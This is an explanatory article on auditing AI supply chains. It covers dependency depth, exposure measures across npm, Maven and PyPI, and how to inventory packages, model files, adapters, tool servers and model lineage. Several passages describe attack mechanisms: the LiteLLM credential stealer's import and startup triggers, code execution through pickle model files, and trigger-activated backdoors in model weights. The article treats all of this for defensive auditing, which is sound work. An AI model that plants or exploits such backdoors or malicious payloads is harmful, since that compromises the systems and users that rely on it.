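# Auditing AI supply chains for flaws in indirect dependencies

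## Dependencies, depth and what it takes for a flaw to do harm

A deployed AI system, such as a support chatbot, consists mostly of parts made by people outside the team: code libraries, a language model, sometimes an older model on which that one is based, and separate programs that the chatbot calls to look things up or to act. A supply-chain audit traces these parts, the parts they depend on, and so on down. Teams usually run one after somebody reports a flaw in a library or a popular model, to find out whether the flaw reaches their system. Often they have never heard of the flawed component, because it came in as a dependency of something their developers chose.

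Most of the vocabulary comes from ordinary software. A package is reusable code that its author publishes for others, and a registry is a public store of packages, such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python or Maven Central for Java. Each package lists the other packages it needs, and the installer fetches those and whatever they need. *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of dom-typer, a small package whose author listed two others. One of them, @babel/polyfill, requires regenerator-runtime, so @babel/polyfill is a direct dependency of dom-typer and regenerator-runtime is a transitive one.

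On Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, many developers make a derived model from a base model instead of training one from scratch. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, list the four operations that the site records. Fine-tuning continues the training on new data. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the base model's weights unchanged. Merging combines two or more models, and quantisation stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory.

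AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, also depend on tool servers. These programs give an agent tools such as file search or database queries, commonly through a standard named the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A tool server has its own dependencies, and its users may know little about what it can do. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that an MCP server declares the inputs and outputs of its tools but not the powers it needs. A server that offers file search may therefore also run operating-system commands. The word "component" covers all of these, as well as datasets and adapters.

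### The dependency graph

A dependency graph shows every component, including the audited system, as a point, with an arrow from each component to every component it uses or was made from. For example, arrows run from the chatbot to its library and from a derived model to its base. Anyone who combines data from several sources has to check the direction of the arrows, because conventions differ. Chen and colleagues use the opposite direction, counting a model's bases as incoming arrows. Each point should be a release rather than a whole project, because a flaw usually affects only some versions of a package.

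A component *c* is reachable from a system *s* if one can get from *s* to *c* by following the arrows. The depth of *c*, or d(*s*, *c*), is the number of arrows on the shortest such route. Direct dependencies have depth one and transitive dependencies have depth two or more. A system is exposed to a flaw if the flawed component is reachable from it at any depth.

If a chatbot runs a model that someone else fine-tuned, that model is at depth one and its base model is at depth two. If the chatbot's own team did the fine-tuning, it makes more sense to treat the fine-tuned model as part of the system and put the base model at depth one, because the team chose it.

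For an example, take two systems, Helpdesk and Search, and four components: an agent framework, a tool server, an HTTP library and a parser. The arrows are these:

- Helpdesk → agent framework
- Helpdesk → tool server
- Search → agent framework
- agent framework → HTTP library
- HTTP library → parser
- tool server → parser

When someone announces a flaw in the parser, an auditor can find every system that depends on it with a single breadth-first search backwards from the parser. The search follows arrows against their direction and covers all the points at one distance before moving on to the next distance. The auditor could instead follow the arrows forwards from each system, but in an organisation with hundreds of systems, this would repeat most of the work each time.

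| Distance from the parser | Points reached for the first time | Arrows followed backwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | parser | (start) |
| 1 | HTTP library, tool server | HTTP library → parser; tool server → parser |
| 2 | agent framework, Helpdesk | agent framework → HTTP library; Helpdesk → tool server |
| 3 | Search | Search → agent framework |

On the last step, the search also reaches Helpdesk again, through the agent framework, but ignores this route because it already has a shorter one. The search visits nearer points first, so it always first reaches a point by a shortest route. The flaw is therefore at depth two for Helpdesk and depth three for Search. The search would not find a third system that used none of these components, and that system would not be exposed to the flaw. The longer route still matters for repairs. If Helpdesk's developers replaced only the tool server, the flaw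 would still reach Helpdesk through the framework.

Bhardwaj applies the same search to agent skills (third-party add-ons for AI agents) and MCP servers, but starts it from every flawed release at once. This gives each system's distance to its nearest flaw, but not the number of flaws it can reach or the depth of each one. To find those, an auditor has to run the search once per flaw.

### Two measures of exposure at depth

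There are two sensible ways to count what an audit would miss if it looked only at direct dependencies, and they are easy to confuse.

The system share is the fraction of exposed systems whose nearest flawed component lies at depth two or more. These are the systems that a direct-only audit would wrongly pass as clean. The pair share takes every pair of a system and a flaw that it can reach, and is the fraction of those pairs at depth two or more. These are the findings that a direct-only audit would leave out of its report. With *f* for a flawed component:

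- system share = (number of systems with min d(*s*, *f*) ≥ 2, the minimum running over all flaws that *s* can reach) ÷ (number of exposed systems)
- pair share = (number of reachable pairs with d(*s*, *f*) ≥ 2) ÷ (number of reachable pairs)

Suppose that, of ten exposed systems, eight each have one flawed direct dependency and nine more flawed components further down. The other two each have a single flawed component, at depth two. The system share is 2 in 10, or 20%. There are 8 × 10 + 2 = 82 pairs, of which 8 × 9 + 2 = 74 lie at depth two or more, so the pair share is 90%. Quoting 90% as the proportion of systems that a direct-only audit would miss would overstate it by a factor of more than four.

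The system share can also be higher than the pair share. If nine systems each have one flaw at depth two, and a tenth has 21 flawed direct dependencies and no deeper flaws, the system share is 90% and the pair share is 9 in 30, or 30%. This pattern is less likely because large dependency trees have most of their components below the first level, which raises the pair share, while a single flawed direct dependency excludes a system from the system share's numerator.

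Some published figures are neither system shares nor pair shares. *Decoding Dependency Risks* (2025), a study of Maven, reports that vulnerabilities affect 31.39% of latest releases directly and 62.89% through up to three levels of transitive dependencies. Both are percentages of all latest releases, exposed or not, and the same release may count towards both, so we can't calculate either share from them.

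### What each kind of flaw needs in order to do harm

Exposure means only that a route exists. Whether harm can follow depends on what sort of flaw lies at the end of it.

A coding vulnerability usually sits in particular functions and does nothing until a program calls one of them. *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation* (Mir, Keshani and Proksch, 2023) checks for such calls in Java packages using a call graph, which shows which functions call which others. In its toy example, an application's Main function calls its own Foo, which calls Bar in package B, and the chain of calls, known as a call path, ends at the vulnerable Zeta in package C. Without a call path to the flawed code, an application contains that code but never runs it, as is the case for many exposed programs. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) examined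 3,831 packages that pin a vulnerable version of a dependency, meaning they require that exact version. Only 312 of them, about 8%, could reach the vulnerable code.

Even when a call path to the flawed function exists, an attacker still has to get the right input to that function. Mir and colleagues acknowledge that their call graphs don't account for this requirement, so some of the packages they count as affected may be safe in practice.

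A malicious release, a version to which an attacker has added harmful code, can do harm even if the system's own code never calls it. npm runs a package's install scripts automatically and with the user's full privileges. According to *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), only 2.2% of packages declare such scripts, few enough that an auditor could list and read those in a given system. In Python, importing a module runs its top-level code, and according to *Python Import as an Execution Boundary* (2026), this includes modules loaded by another import. Attackers prefer to act early. Of the malicious PyPI packages analysed in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), 94.4% acted at installation, 4.2% at import and under 2% at run time.

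Both triggers appeared within one AI library in March 2026, when somebody added a credential stealer to two releases of LiteLLM, which developers use to call language models from different providers. In version 1.82.7, the stealer was in a file for the library's proxy server. Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that a program had to import the package for the stealer to run. Version 1.82.8 added a file of a type that Python executes whenever it starts. FutureSearch (2026), a company that reported the attack on the day, found that this file ran in every Python process in an environment containing the package, so even a program that never mentioned LiteLLM would trigger the stealer.

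A call-path check fails for a release like that because it would clear every system that installed LiteLLM but did not use it. Inspecting only the deployed system can also mislead, because the harm falls on whichever machine installed the release, which may be a developer's laptop or a build server. *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025), which draws 47 indicators of malice from 370 Python packages, includes payloads that run only under certain conditions, so a trial installation can show no problems even when a package is malicious.

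Model files can carry code too. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, loads models through pickle, a Python format that can run arbitrary code when a program opens the file. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced 16,977 flagged models from Hugging Face to the software that refers to them. They write that a model with this flaw poses little practical risk if nobody loads it, but becomes a concrete threat when a developer passes it to a loading function with permissive settings. One such setting in the Transformers library, trust_remote_code=True, lets code from the model's online repository run during loading. An auditor therefore needs to know the file's format and the line of code that loads it, not just the model's name. The format can differ between a model and its fine-tuned versions. Of 24 models fine-tuned from one flagged sentiment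 classifier, four had switched to safetensors, a format built to hold no executable code, and the rest had kept the older format.

A harmful behaviour can also sit in a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The standard example is a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until its input contains some trigger, perhaps an odd phrase. The model passes every request through its weights, so asking whether the system calls the flawed part is not much use. But the behaviour may no longer be there. If the deployed model was derived from the flawed one, the behaviour must have survived every fine-tuning, merge or quantisation in between. Chen and colleagues found that such steps left some risks almost unchanged while raising or lowering others. Even if the behaviour survives, someone has to send the input that triggers it, on purpose or by accident.

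Warnings about a model do not always specify which condition applies. The database used in the study by Nguyen and colleagues includes both threats that take effect when a program loads the file and backdoors that are activated by a trigger input, so an auditor who finds a flagged model has to look up which kind the flag refers to.

### Exposed and affected

A system is affected if it is exposed and the flaw can do harm in it. The flaw can do harm if the system calls the vulnerable function on input an attacker can influence, a machine installs or imports the malicious release, a program loads the unsafe file, or the flawed behaviour has survived and something can trigger it. Provided the graph has no missing arrows, the exposed systems include every affected system, along with many that are not affected.

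In the example above, Helpdesk and Search are both exposed to the parser. Suppose the vulnerable function unpacks compressed files, the tool server calls it on files that customers upload, and the HTTP library never calls it. Then only Helpdesk is affected. If the announcement had instead concerned a release of the parser that runs malicious code when installed, both would be affected as soon as they installed it, whether or not anything called the parser.

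Software suppliers can already declare whether a flaw in a component affects their product by issuing a VEX document, a machine-readable security advisory that marks the product as not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, sets out five justifications for "not affected". One is that the product does not contain the component, so it is not exposed. The other four apply to products that do contain it: the shipped copy lacks the vulnerable code, the code never executes, an attacker cannot control it, or a built-in protection blocks the attack. As an example of code that never executes, the guidance cites Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library. Applications that used OpenSSL only to generate random numbers never called the flawed code, so they were not vulnerable.

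CISA treats such a statement as an assertion by whoever wrote the document, and the reader may choose not to accept it. An attacker may be able to force a program onto a path it does not normally take, and the guidance does not cover attacks that chain several flaws together. The five justifications suit code better than model weights. None of them quite describes a harmful behaviour that fine-tuning has removed. "Vulnerable code not present" comes closest, but a supplier who used it for a model would need tests of the model to support it.

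Other authors use these words differently, so their figures may not be directly comparable. Bhardwaj calls components "transitively affected" if they are exposed in the sense used here, without checking whether the flaw can take effect. Mir and colleagues call exposed packages "potentially affected" and those with a call path "actually affected". In the Python study of pinned dependencies, the choice between the two meanings changes the count by a factor of twelve.

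## How much software exposure lies at depth two or more

Public software registries are a good place to measure exposure through indirect dependencies because researchers can trace millions of dependency trees and check them against public databases of known flaws. In the counts that cover many flaws and separate direct from indirect exposure, 54% to 69% of exposed packages have no flawed direct dependency, so an audit of direct dependencies alone would miss them. The figure for finished applications is lower, at 27% to 41%.

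### Three million Java packages

Mir and colleagues made the most detailed of these counts. They took about 3 million package versions, from some 200,000 projects, that developers published on Maven Central between September 2021 and September 2022. They compared the dependencies of these versions with 1,306 security reports from four public sources. For each version they checked whether any dependency had a known flaw, and also whether a call path led from the version's own code to the flawed function. They ran both checks twice, on direct dependencies alone and on the whole dependency tree, which gives four settings:

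| Check | Direct dependencies only | Whole tree |
|---|---|---|
| Some dependency has a known flaw | 369,000 versions | about 1.19 million versions |
| A call path leads to a flawed function | about 7,600 versions | about 14,100 versions |

The authors give the call-path counts only as powers of ten, so those two figures are approximate.

The 1.19 million exposed versions make up about 40% of the dataset. Of these, 31% have a flawed direct dependency. The other 69%, about 820,000 versions, have no known flaw in any package their developers chose. That 69% is the system share defined earlier, with package versions as the systems.

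The paper's abstract reports that about a third of packages turn out to be vulnerable only when one considers the whole tree. This looks different from the 69% because the abstract uses all 3 million versions as its base, including those with no exposure. Dividing 820,000 by 3 million gives about 27%, so "about a third" is a generous rounding. The 27% is the chance that a package picked at random from the registry has exposure that a direct-only audit would miss, while the 69% is the proportion of exposed packages that such an audit would miss.

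The call-path check marked every function changed by the fix for each flaw. It then built a call graph for each package version and its whole dependency tree, and searched the graph for a route to a marked function. Only 1.2% of the exposed versions had one.

Depth matters less among these affected versions. Checking direct dependencies alone finds 53% or 56% of them (the paper gives both figures), so 44% to 47% are found only at depth two or more, compared with 69% of the exposed versions. The counts in the table suggest that this is because flawed functions at greater depth are less likely to be called. About 2% of the versions with a flawed direct dependency call the flawed function in it, while at most 0.8% of the versions exposed only at greater depth have a call path. Developers presumably call the packages they chose themselves, while a package several levels down may serve a feature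 they never use.

Building call graphs for large dependency trees is slow, so the study also tested stopping the analysis early. Stopping at depth three still finds 94% of the affected versions. The study estimates that this would make the analysis of the largest trees about six times faster, since affected versions with three levels of dependencies have a median of 24 dependencies and those with six or more levels have a median of 147. It cautions that missing the other 6% may be unacceptable where security is at stake. The 94% is also a share of versions, not of flaws. A version counts as found once the search reaches one flaw, even if others lie deeper. There is little reason to stop early in an audit of a few hundred systems, because the full study took two months on one large server, or under two seconds per package version.

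### Widespread flaws and harmful flaws

The number of exposed systems is a poor guide to which flaws do harm. Mir and colleagues list the ten flaws that expose the most package versions. A flaw in netty-codec-http, part of a networking framework, ranks second on the list by exposure but seventh by call path. It exposes 142,177 versions, of which 90, or about one in 1,600, have a call path to it. A flaw in dom4j, an XML library, ranks sixth by exposure but first by call path. It exposes 47,820 versions, of which 1,438, or one in 33, have a call path to it.

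The ten flaws together account for at most 31% of the affected versions, so repairing all ten would leave more than two thirds of those versions with call paths to other flaws. The paper's claim that the ten account for 66% of exposed versions may be too high, because it adds up ten separate counts and so counts a version exposed to both netty and dom4j twice.

None of this applies to malicious releases such as those of LiteLLM, for which the count of exposed systems is the one that matters.

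### What a call graph gets wrong

A static call graph comes from reading the code without running it, and it can contain paths that no program would ever take. Mir and colleagues used class hierarchy analysis, a fast way to build such a graph. Suppose a program calls the read method of an object declared as a Parser, and Parser has two variants, JsonParser and XmlParser. The analysis includes calls to both variants, so if XmlParser has a flaw, the graph shows a path to it even if the program only creates a JsonParser.

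Other choices in the study add more paths. It treats every function that is not private as a possible starting point, because some other program might call it. That makes sense for a library, but in a deployed application most of those functions have no outside callers. The graph also ignores conditions, so a call that happens only under an obscure setting looks the same as one that always happens. And a repair may change functions that were never dangerous, which the study would still have marked as flawed.

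Static call graphs also miss real paths. Java programs can use reflection, in which the program reads the name of a class or method from, say, a configuration file and then calls it, so the code contains no ordinary call for the tool to find. Large Java frameworks do this routinely. The study missed further paths because security reports do not always link to the repair. Where the researchers found no repair, they had no functions to mark, so no version could count as affected by that flaw.

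The 1.2% could therefore be too high or too low. An auditor who finds a call path has good reason to look at that system first. Finding none is weaker evidence, especially in code that relies on reflection.

Python, the language of most AI libraries, is harder to analyse than Java. A Java variable has a declared type, which limits the methods that a call can refer to. Python does not require one, so when a program calls client.send(), an analysis tool has to work out what client might be from earlier code. Python programs can also replace a function or compute the name of a module to import while they run.

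Many Python packages are also thin layers over compiled C or C++ libraries, so a call path may have to cross from one language to another. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* addresses this problem. In one of its examples, the package scppin depends on igraph, which bundles its own copy of the C library libxml2, and libxml2 has a known flaw. Bundled copies like this do not appear in the list of Python dependencies, so a graph built from those lists alone will have no arrow from igraph to libxml2.

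All the packages in that study have the flawed library at depth two, because the authors looked for packages that depend on a package that bundles it. For each flaw, they started from a popular package that could already reach the flawed function in its bundled library, so half of the path was already known to exist. The difference between the 8% that can reach the flawed code and the 1.2% for Maven therefore doesn't show whether Python programs are more at risk than Java ones.

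### Packages and applications in npm and RubyGems

The share at depth two or more is almost the same for npm as for Maven. In *Demystifying the Vulnerability Propagation and Its Evolution via Dependency Trees*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022) worked out the dependency trees of more than ten million package versions. About a quarter of these (2,711,222) were exposed. Of those, 903,569 (33%) had a flawed direct dependency, and the other 67% were exposed only at depth two or more. The result was nearly the same for the latest version of each package alone.

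Liu and colleagues built dependency trees by imitating npm's installation rules, such as reusing a copy of a package already installed higher in the tree if its version is acceptable. About 91% of their trees exactly matched real installations, compared with 53% for a common tool that omits some of the rules. Both methods found around 98% of the flawed packages, but their method recovered 93% of the routes to those packages and the simpler tool only 78%. A rough tree is therefore good enough for deciding whether a system is exposed, but less reliable for working out how the flaw reaches it.

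The same study counted 88 million routes to flawed packages and found that nearly 90% were longer than three steps. This percentage counts every route separately, so it is not the share of flaws or of systems at that depth. An exposed version had on average about four flawed packages in its tree and 33 routes to them. For half of the exposed versions, all of these routes ran through a single direct dependency.

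Zerouali, Mens and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Security Vulnerabilities*, looked at applications as well as packages. They examined npm and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, as both stood in January 2020. Besides 842,697 packages, they followed the dependencies of 24,593 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use packages from one of the registries but are not packages themselves. They report how many were exposed at all and how many had a flawed direct dependency. Subtracting the second number from the first gives those exposed only at depth two or more:

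| | Exposed | With a flawed direct dependency | Exposed only at depth two or more | The same, as a share of the exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm packages | 42.1% | 15.7% | 26.4% | 63% |
| RubyGems packages | 39.0% | 17.8% | 21.2% | 54% |
| GitHub projects using npm | 79% | 47% | 32% | 41% |
| GitHub projects using RubyGems | 74.1% | 54% | 20.1% | 27% |

The paper also reports that 36.5% of npm packages are "indirectly exposed". This figure includes packages that have a flawed direct dependency as well as a deeper one, so it is not the share that a direct-only audit would miss.

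The rows for GitHub projects are probably the better guide for an organisation auditing its own systems, since a deployed system is an application. Applications tend to declare more direct dependencies than packages do, with about ten each in this study against fewer than five. This makes it more likely that at least one direct dependency has a known flaw, which is enough for a direct-only audit to flag the application. Applications were still far more likely than packages to be exposed at all, and about a third of all the npm projects were exposed only through indirect dependencies.

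A direct-only audit may flag a project and still miss most of its flaws. Among the dependencies of the npm projects, Zerouali and colleagues found 11,969 flawed direct ones and 87,062 flawed indirect ones. If each flawed package counts as one flaw, the pair share is 88%. For the RubyGems projects, the counts were 11,034 and 46,682, or 81%. A direct-only audit would have wrongly cleared 41% of the exposed npm projects and missed 88% of the flawed packages across all of them.

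Most flawed packages are transitive dependencies because most packages are. In the npm projects, about 95% of dependencies were transitive. About 3% of these had a known flaw, compared with about 8% of direct dependencies. In the RubyGems projects, the two rates were nearly equal.

The authors recorded the depth of each exposed package's deepest flawed dependency. In npm, the number of packages increased with depth up to depth four, then fell, while in RubyGems it fell from depth one onwards. The deepest flawed dependency was at depth 16 in npm and depth 10 in RubyGems.

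### Log4j

Audits often start with a single newly disclosed flaw, such as the one in Log4j, a logging library for Java. That flaw, made public on 9 December 2021, let attackers run code on other people's machines through a feature that many versions enabled by default. A week later, Google (2021) counted 35,863 packages on Maven Central, more than 8% of the registry, with at least one version that depended on the affected code. Security advisories for Maven affect 2% of packages on average, and the median is less than 0.1%.

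Only about 7,000 of the packages depended on Log4j directly. For more than 80%, the nearest affected copy was at depth two or more. Google reports that it was five levels down for the majority and nine for some.

Google originally counted packages that depended on either log4j-core or log4j-api, because the first security notice named both parts of the library. It later added a correction, after it emerged that only log4j-core had the flaw. On 19 December the count for log4j-core alone was just over 17,000 packages, about 4% of the registry. The correction gives no new breakdown by depth, so the 80% figure still applies to the larger count. Writers have continued to quote that larger count, including Mir and colleagues more than a year later. Auditors should check exactly which component has the flaw before tracing anything, because here that check alone halved the list of exposed packages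 without any analysis of call paths.

The share at depth is higher for Log4j than the 69% that Mir and colleagues found for Maven as a whole, perhaps partly because the Log4j figure covers a single flaw. When a study covers hundreds of flaws, a package with one deep in its tree may well have another in a direct dependency, so it doesn't count as exposed only at depth. This can't happen with a single flaw. The system share and the pair share are also equal in that case, because each exposed system forms exactly one pair.

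### Counts that do not separate direct from deeper exposure

Several newer studies are larger or more recent, but none of them gives the share at depth two or more.

Ul Haq, Wang and Allison (2025), in *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central*, examined about 4.1 million Maven releases. They found that 1% had a known flaw of their own, while another 46.8% had none but were exposed to one through their dependencies. They call this second group "transitively" affected, a term that usually refers only to indirect dependencies, but they include direct dependencies too. The 46.8% therefore does not measure exposure at depth two or more.

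The same paper reports that a flawed project has, on average, 17,993 dependent releases at depth one and 142,948 at depth two, about eight times as many. These averages count dependents of every release of the project, including many that use versions without the flaw. They also count the same releases repeatedly. Multiplying the depth-two average by only the 1,119 flawed projects, out of 1,411, that had direct dependents gives about 160 million, eleven times the number of releases in the whole dataset. The figures show that the number of dependents grows quickly with each step, but not how many systems a typical flaw reaches.

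Robinson and colleagues analysed the default or latest version of 1,077,946 randomly chosen npm packages and found known flaws in the dependency networks of 21.6%. That is about half the share Zerouali and colleagues report for npm. The difference seems to arise mainly because Zerouali and colleagues left out packages with no dependencies, which make up nearly 39% of the newer sample. Among packages that do have dependencies, the newer figure is about a third. The two studies also used different flaw databases.

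Robinson and colleagues chart how many packages of any kind sit at each level in the dependency trees of packages exposed to one common flaw. The chart peaks at levels four to six, but it doesn't measure how deep flaws lie. Their more useful result is that exposure is concentrated. Half of the 2.15 million occurrences they found come from 23 flaws, because those flaws sit in hubs, packages on which very many others depend. They conclude that repairing these few flaws would do a great deal of good. It would certainly remove a great many alerts, but it is less clear that it would protect as many systems, because the most widespread flaws in Maven rarely had a call path leading to them.

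PyPI has the weakest data on depth. Mahon, Hou and Yao (2025), in *PyPitfall*, traced 67 flaws through the dependency trees of 378,573 packages. A Python package usually accepts a range of versions of each dependency, and the authors use this to separate certain exposure from possible exposure. Let *S* be the set of versions that a package accepts and *V* the set of versions with the flaw:

- the exposure is guaranteed if every accepted version has the flaw (*S* ⊆ *V*)
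- it is potential if some accepted versions have the flaw and others do not.

The study found guaranteed exposure in 4,655 packages, or 1.2%, and potential exposure in another 141,044, or 37%. The dependency paths had an average depth of 4.1 for guaranteed exposures and 6.2 for potential ones. The study does not report how many packages were exposed only at depth two or more, and that number can't be worked out from the averages.

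The count of potential exposures is probably too high. Two dependencies of the same package may both need a third, and if one of them requires a recent version, an older flawed version is ruled out. The study's design allows for this, but its program checks each dependency path separately and can count an exposure that another path would have prevented. One HTTP library, urllib3, accounts for 71% of the potential exposures. Other gaps lower the figures. The 67 flaws came from a search for the phrase "Python library", which covers a small part of what the databases hold, and the dependencies of 39% of packages could not be determined.

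Mahon and colleagues suggest that flawed packages tend to sit deeper than others, since the average package has only 2.3 levels of dependencies. I would not rely on this comparison, because a package with a very deep tree adds many long paths to the average depth of flawed packages but only one value to the average number of levels.

### How dependency trees grow in different ecosystems

A share measured in Maven may not hold elsewhere, because dependency trees may grow differently in different languages. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, compared ten ecosystems by dividing each project's number of transitive dependencies by its number of direct ones. Maven had by far the highest average, with 24.7 transitive dependencies for each direct one, against 4.3 for npm, 1.5 for PyPI and 0.3 for CocoaPods, which serves Apple's platforms.

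The sample is small, with 50 popular projects from each ecosystem, and a few extreme projects dominate the averages. The median ratio is 4.0 for Maven and about 1 for both npm and PyPI. Arafat also included npm packages that developers need only while writing and testing, but for Maven included only those needed to compile and run the software. This raises npm's count of direct dependencies and probably lowers its ratio. The average total size is similar, at 84 packages for npm and 80 for Maven.

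Arafat estimates how far a flaw would spread, though without measuring any flaws, by multiplying the number of projects that depend directly on a package by the average ratio for its ecosystem. By this estimate, a flaw in a Maven package would reach more than 24 times as many projects as depend on the package directly. But the ratio describes how many packages a project uses, which is weak evidence of how many projects use a particular package. Google originally counted about four indirect dependents of Log4j for every direct one.

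### The figures side by side

The last column gives the system share unless the row says otherwise.

| Study | Ecosystem | Unit counted | Measure | Share at depth two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mir and colleagues | Maven | Package versions from one year | Exposed to any known flaw | 69% |
| Mir and colleagues | Maven | Package versions from one year | Call path to a flawed function | 44–47% |
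| Google | Maven | Packages with any exposed version | Exposed to Log4j, before the correction | over 80% |
| Ul Haq and colleagues | Maven | Releases | Exposed through any dependency (46.8%) | not reported |
| Liu and colleagues | npm | All package versions | Exposed to any known flaw | 67% |
| Zerouali and colleagues | npm; RubyGems | Latest package versions | Exposed to any known flaw | 63%; 54% |
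| Zerouali and colleagues | npm; RubyGems | GitHub projects | Exposed to any known flaw | 41%; 27% |
| Zerouali and colleagues | npm; RubyGems | Flawed dependencies of GitHub projects | Pair share | 88%; 81% |
| Robinson and colleagues | npm | Default or latest package versions | Known flaw in the dependency network (21.6%) | not reported |
| Mahon and colleagues | PyPI | Latest package versions | Guaranteed (1.2%) or potential (37%) exposure | not reported |
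| *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* | PyPI | Packages that pin a flawed version | Call path to a bundled library (8%) | all, by design |
| Arafat | Ten ecosystems | Popular projects | Transitive dependencies per direct one | not reported |

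## Listing the components of a deployed AI system

The analysis so far assumes that the auditor already has a dependency graph. The registry supplies most of the graph for public packages, but for a deployed AI system the auditor has to assemble it from the installed software, the model files, publishers' descriptions of their models, and the configuration of any tools. If the graph is missing a link, the system will look unexposed to flaws in anything beyond that link, so a useful inventory also marks what the auditor could not determine.

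### Installed packages

The best place to start is the machine or container image that runs the system. A container image is a packaged copy of a program and the software it needs. The project's own list of dependencies is less reliable because it often accepts a range of versions, and the installer chooses among them when it runs. Two images built from the same list a month apart can therefore contain different releases. For Python, the command `pip inspect` reports each installed package, its exact version and the packages it requires, so the auditor can draw the dependency graph from the output. For JavaScript, `npm ls --all` reports similar information.

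Exact versions also resolve the cases that Mahon and colleagues could count only as potential exposures, because they show whether the installed copy has the flaw.

Anyone who receives a component list from a supplier should check whether it was made before, during or after the build, because a list made from source code before the build may differ from what ends up running. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with agencies from more than a dozen countries, asks for this information, which it calls the "generation context".

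This step takes one command per image, so it takes little work even for hundreds of systems. It misses libraries bundled inside a package, such as the copy of libxml2 in igraph, and code that developers copied from elsewhere. Tools that analyse compiled files can find some of these. The step also misses packages that exist only on build servers and developers' laptops. An audit for malicious releases like those of LiteLLM has to cover those machines as well.

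### Model files

A model's name does not identify its weights, because publishers on Hugging Face can replace the files in a repository. A program that requests a model by name alone gets the latest revision. Over 17 weeks in 2025, Chen and colleagues found 145,445 models, or 8% of those on the site, whose changes after release looked substantive. Only 1,899 repositories used the field that points users to a newer version.

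The auditor should record the repository, the revision and a cryptographic hash of each file that the system loads. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing even one byte produces a different string. Computing it requires reading the whole file, which takes minutes for a large model. If a later warning lists the same hash, the system has the flawed file. A file with a different hash may still contain the flaw, because fine-tuning a model, quantising it or even just converting it to another format changes the hash.

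When a system calls a hosted model through a provider's online interface, the auditor has no model file to hash. The auditor can record the provider, the exact model name and the dates of use, but should mark the hash as unknown, and usually the model's origins too.

### Adapters, tokenisers, chat templates and loading code

Several smaller files affect what a model does, and each may come from a different publisher. An adapter often has its own repository. The tokeniser splits text into the units the model processes. The chat template is a short script that arranges a conversation's messages into the single text the model reads. Some models also need custom loading code, which a program may download from the model's repository. Each of these needs its own entry, with a revision and a hash.

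Prompt templates are easy to overlook. Of the 378 popular text-generation models that Chen and colleagues examined, 311 support a template, but 105 of those provided none. A team that deploys such a model has to write a template or copy one from elsewhere. Some quantised formats store the template inside the model file, and serving software often lets an operator substitute another at start-up. Someone therefore has to read the serving configuration as well as list the files in the model's folder. Reading the configuration takes longer than the earlier steps and requires knowing how the system starts.

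Even a careful reading can miss files that the program downloads while running. A trial run without internet access will reveal many of these, because the downloads fail.

### Plugins and tool servers

For an agent, the auditor also lists the plugins and tool servers named in the application's configuration. A tool server on the organisation's own machines is a program with installed packages, so the first step also applies to it. If another company runs the server, the auditor cannot see its packages and can record only the operator, the address and the available tools. This part of the inventory probably goes out of date fastest, since users can often add tools without a new release of the system.

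### Declared parents

The last step is to trace each model's lineage, the record of which models it came from and by what operation. On Hugging Face, a publisher can name a model's parent on its model card, the page that describes the model. The auditor looks up the parent, then the parent's parent, and so on, until reaching a model whose card names no parent, which appears to be the root. For a merged model, the auditor has to trace every parent.

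These lookups take almost no effort, but publishers often leave the field empty. To measure how often, Chen and colleagues drew their 378 models from the most-downloaded tenth of text-generation models. Two of the researchers independently checked each model against official documentation and code repositories, and a third settled disagreements.

| | Correct declaration, or none needed | Wrong or missing declaration | Total |
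|---|---|---|---|
| Declares a parent | 172 | 5 | 177 |
| Declares no parent | 122 | 79 | 201 |

Of the 177 declarations, 172 (97.2%) were correct. But 79 derived models had no declared parent, so only 172 of 251 derived models (68.5%) had a correct declaration. An auditor can generally trust a declared parent, but a missing declaration is weak evidence that a model has no parent, since 39% of the models in this sample without a declared parent were derived from another model.

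Even the few errors may matter less than they seem. The paper describes one mislabelled model, mlx-community/Qwen3-0.6B, which is a format conversion recorded as a fine-tune. That label would mislead someone estimating whether a flaw in the parent model survived, but the graph still links the model to the right parent.

Some publishers forget to fill in the field that links a model to the one it was made from. Google's gemma-2b-it, for instance, did not link to the model it was tuned from. Others can't label the relationship accurately because Hugging Face has no label for format conversion, pruning or distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one). Training data is even harder to trace. Of the 371 sampled models that needed a dataset reference, 285 had none.

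### How missing links hide depth

When a derived model doesn't declare its parent, the parent's own ancestors are hidden too. If each derived model declares its parent with probability *r* = 0.685, independently of the others, then a lineage with *n* links between the deployed model and the root is fully visible with probability *r*ⁿ. This is 47% for two links and 32% for three.

Independence is only an assumption. Chen and colleagues checked one step per model, so they did not measure whether omissions cluster in the same lineages. They may well cluster, because one publisher often makes several models in a row, and a publisher who leaves the field empty once will probably do it again. At one extreme, publishers declare either all the links in a lineage or none, and 68.5% of lineages are fully visible whatever their length. At the other extreme, no lineage has more than one omission. In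 that case, 31.5% of two-link lineages are missing the first link and a different 31.5% are missing the second, which leaves 37% fully visible.

| Links to the root | Fully visible if omissions are independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | 47% | 37% | 69% |
| 3 | 32% | 6% | 69% |
| 4 | 22% | 0% | 69% |

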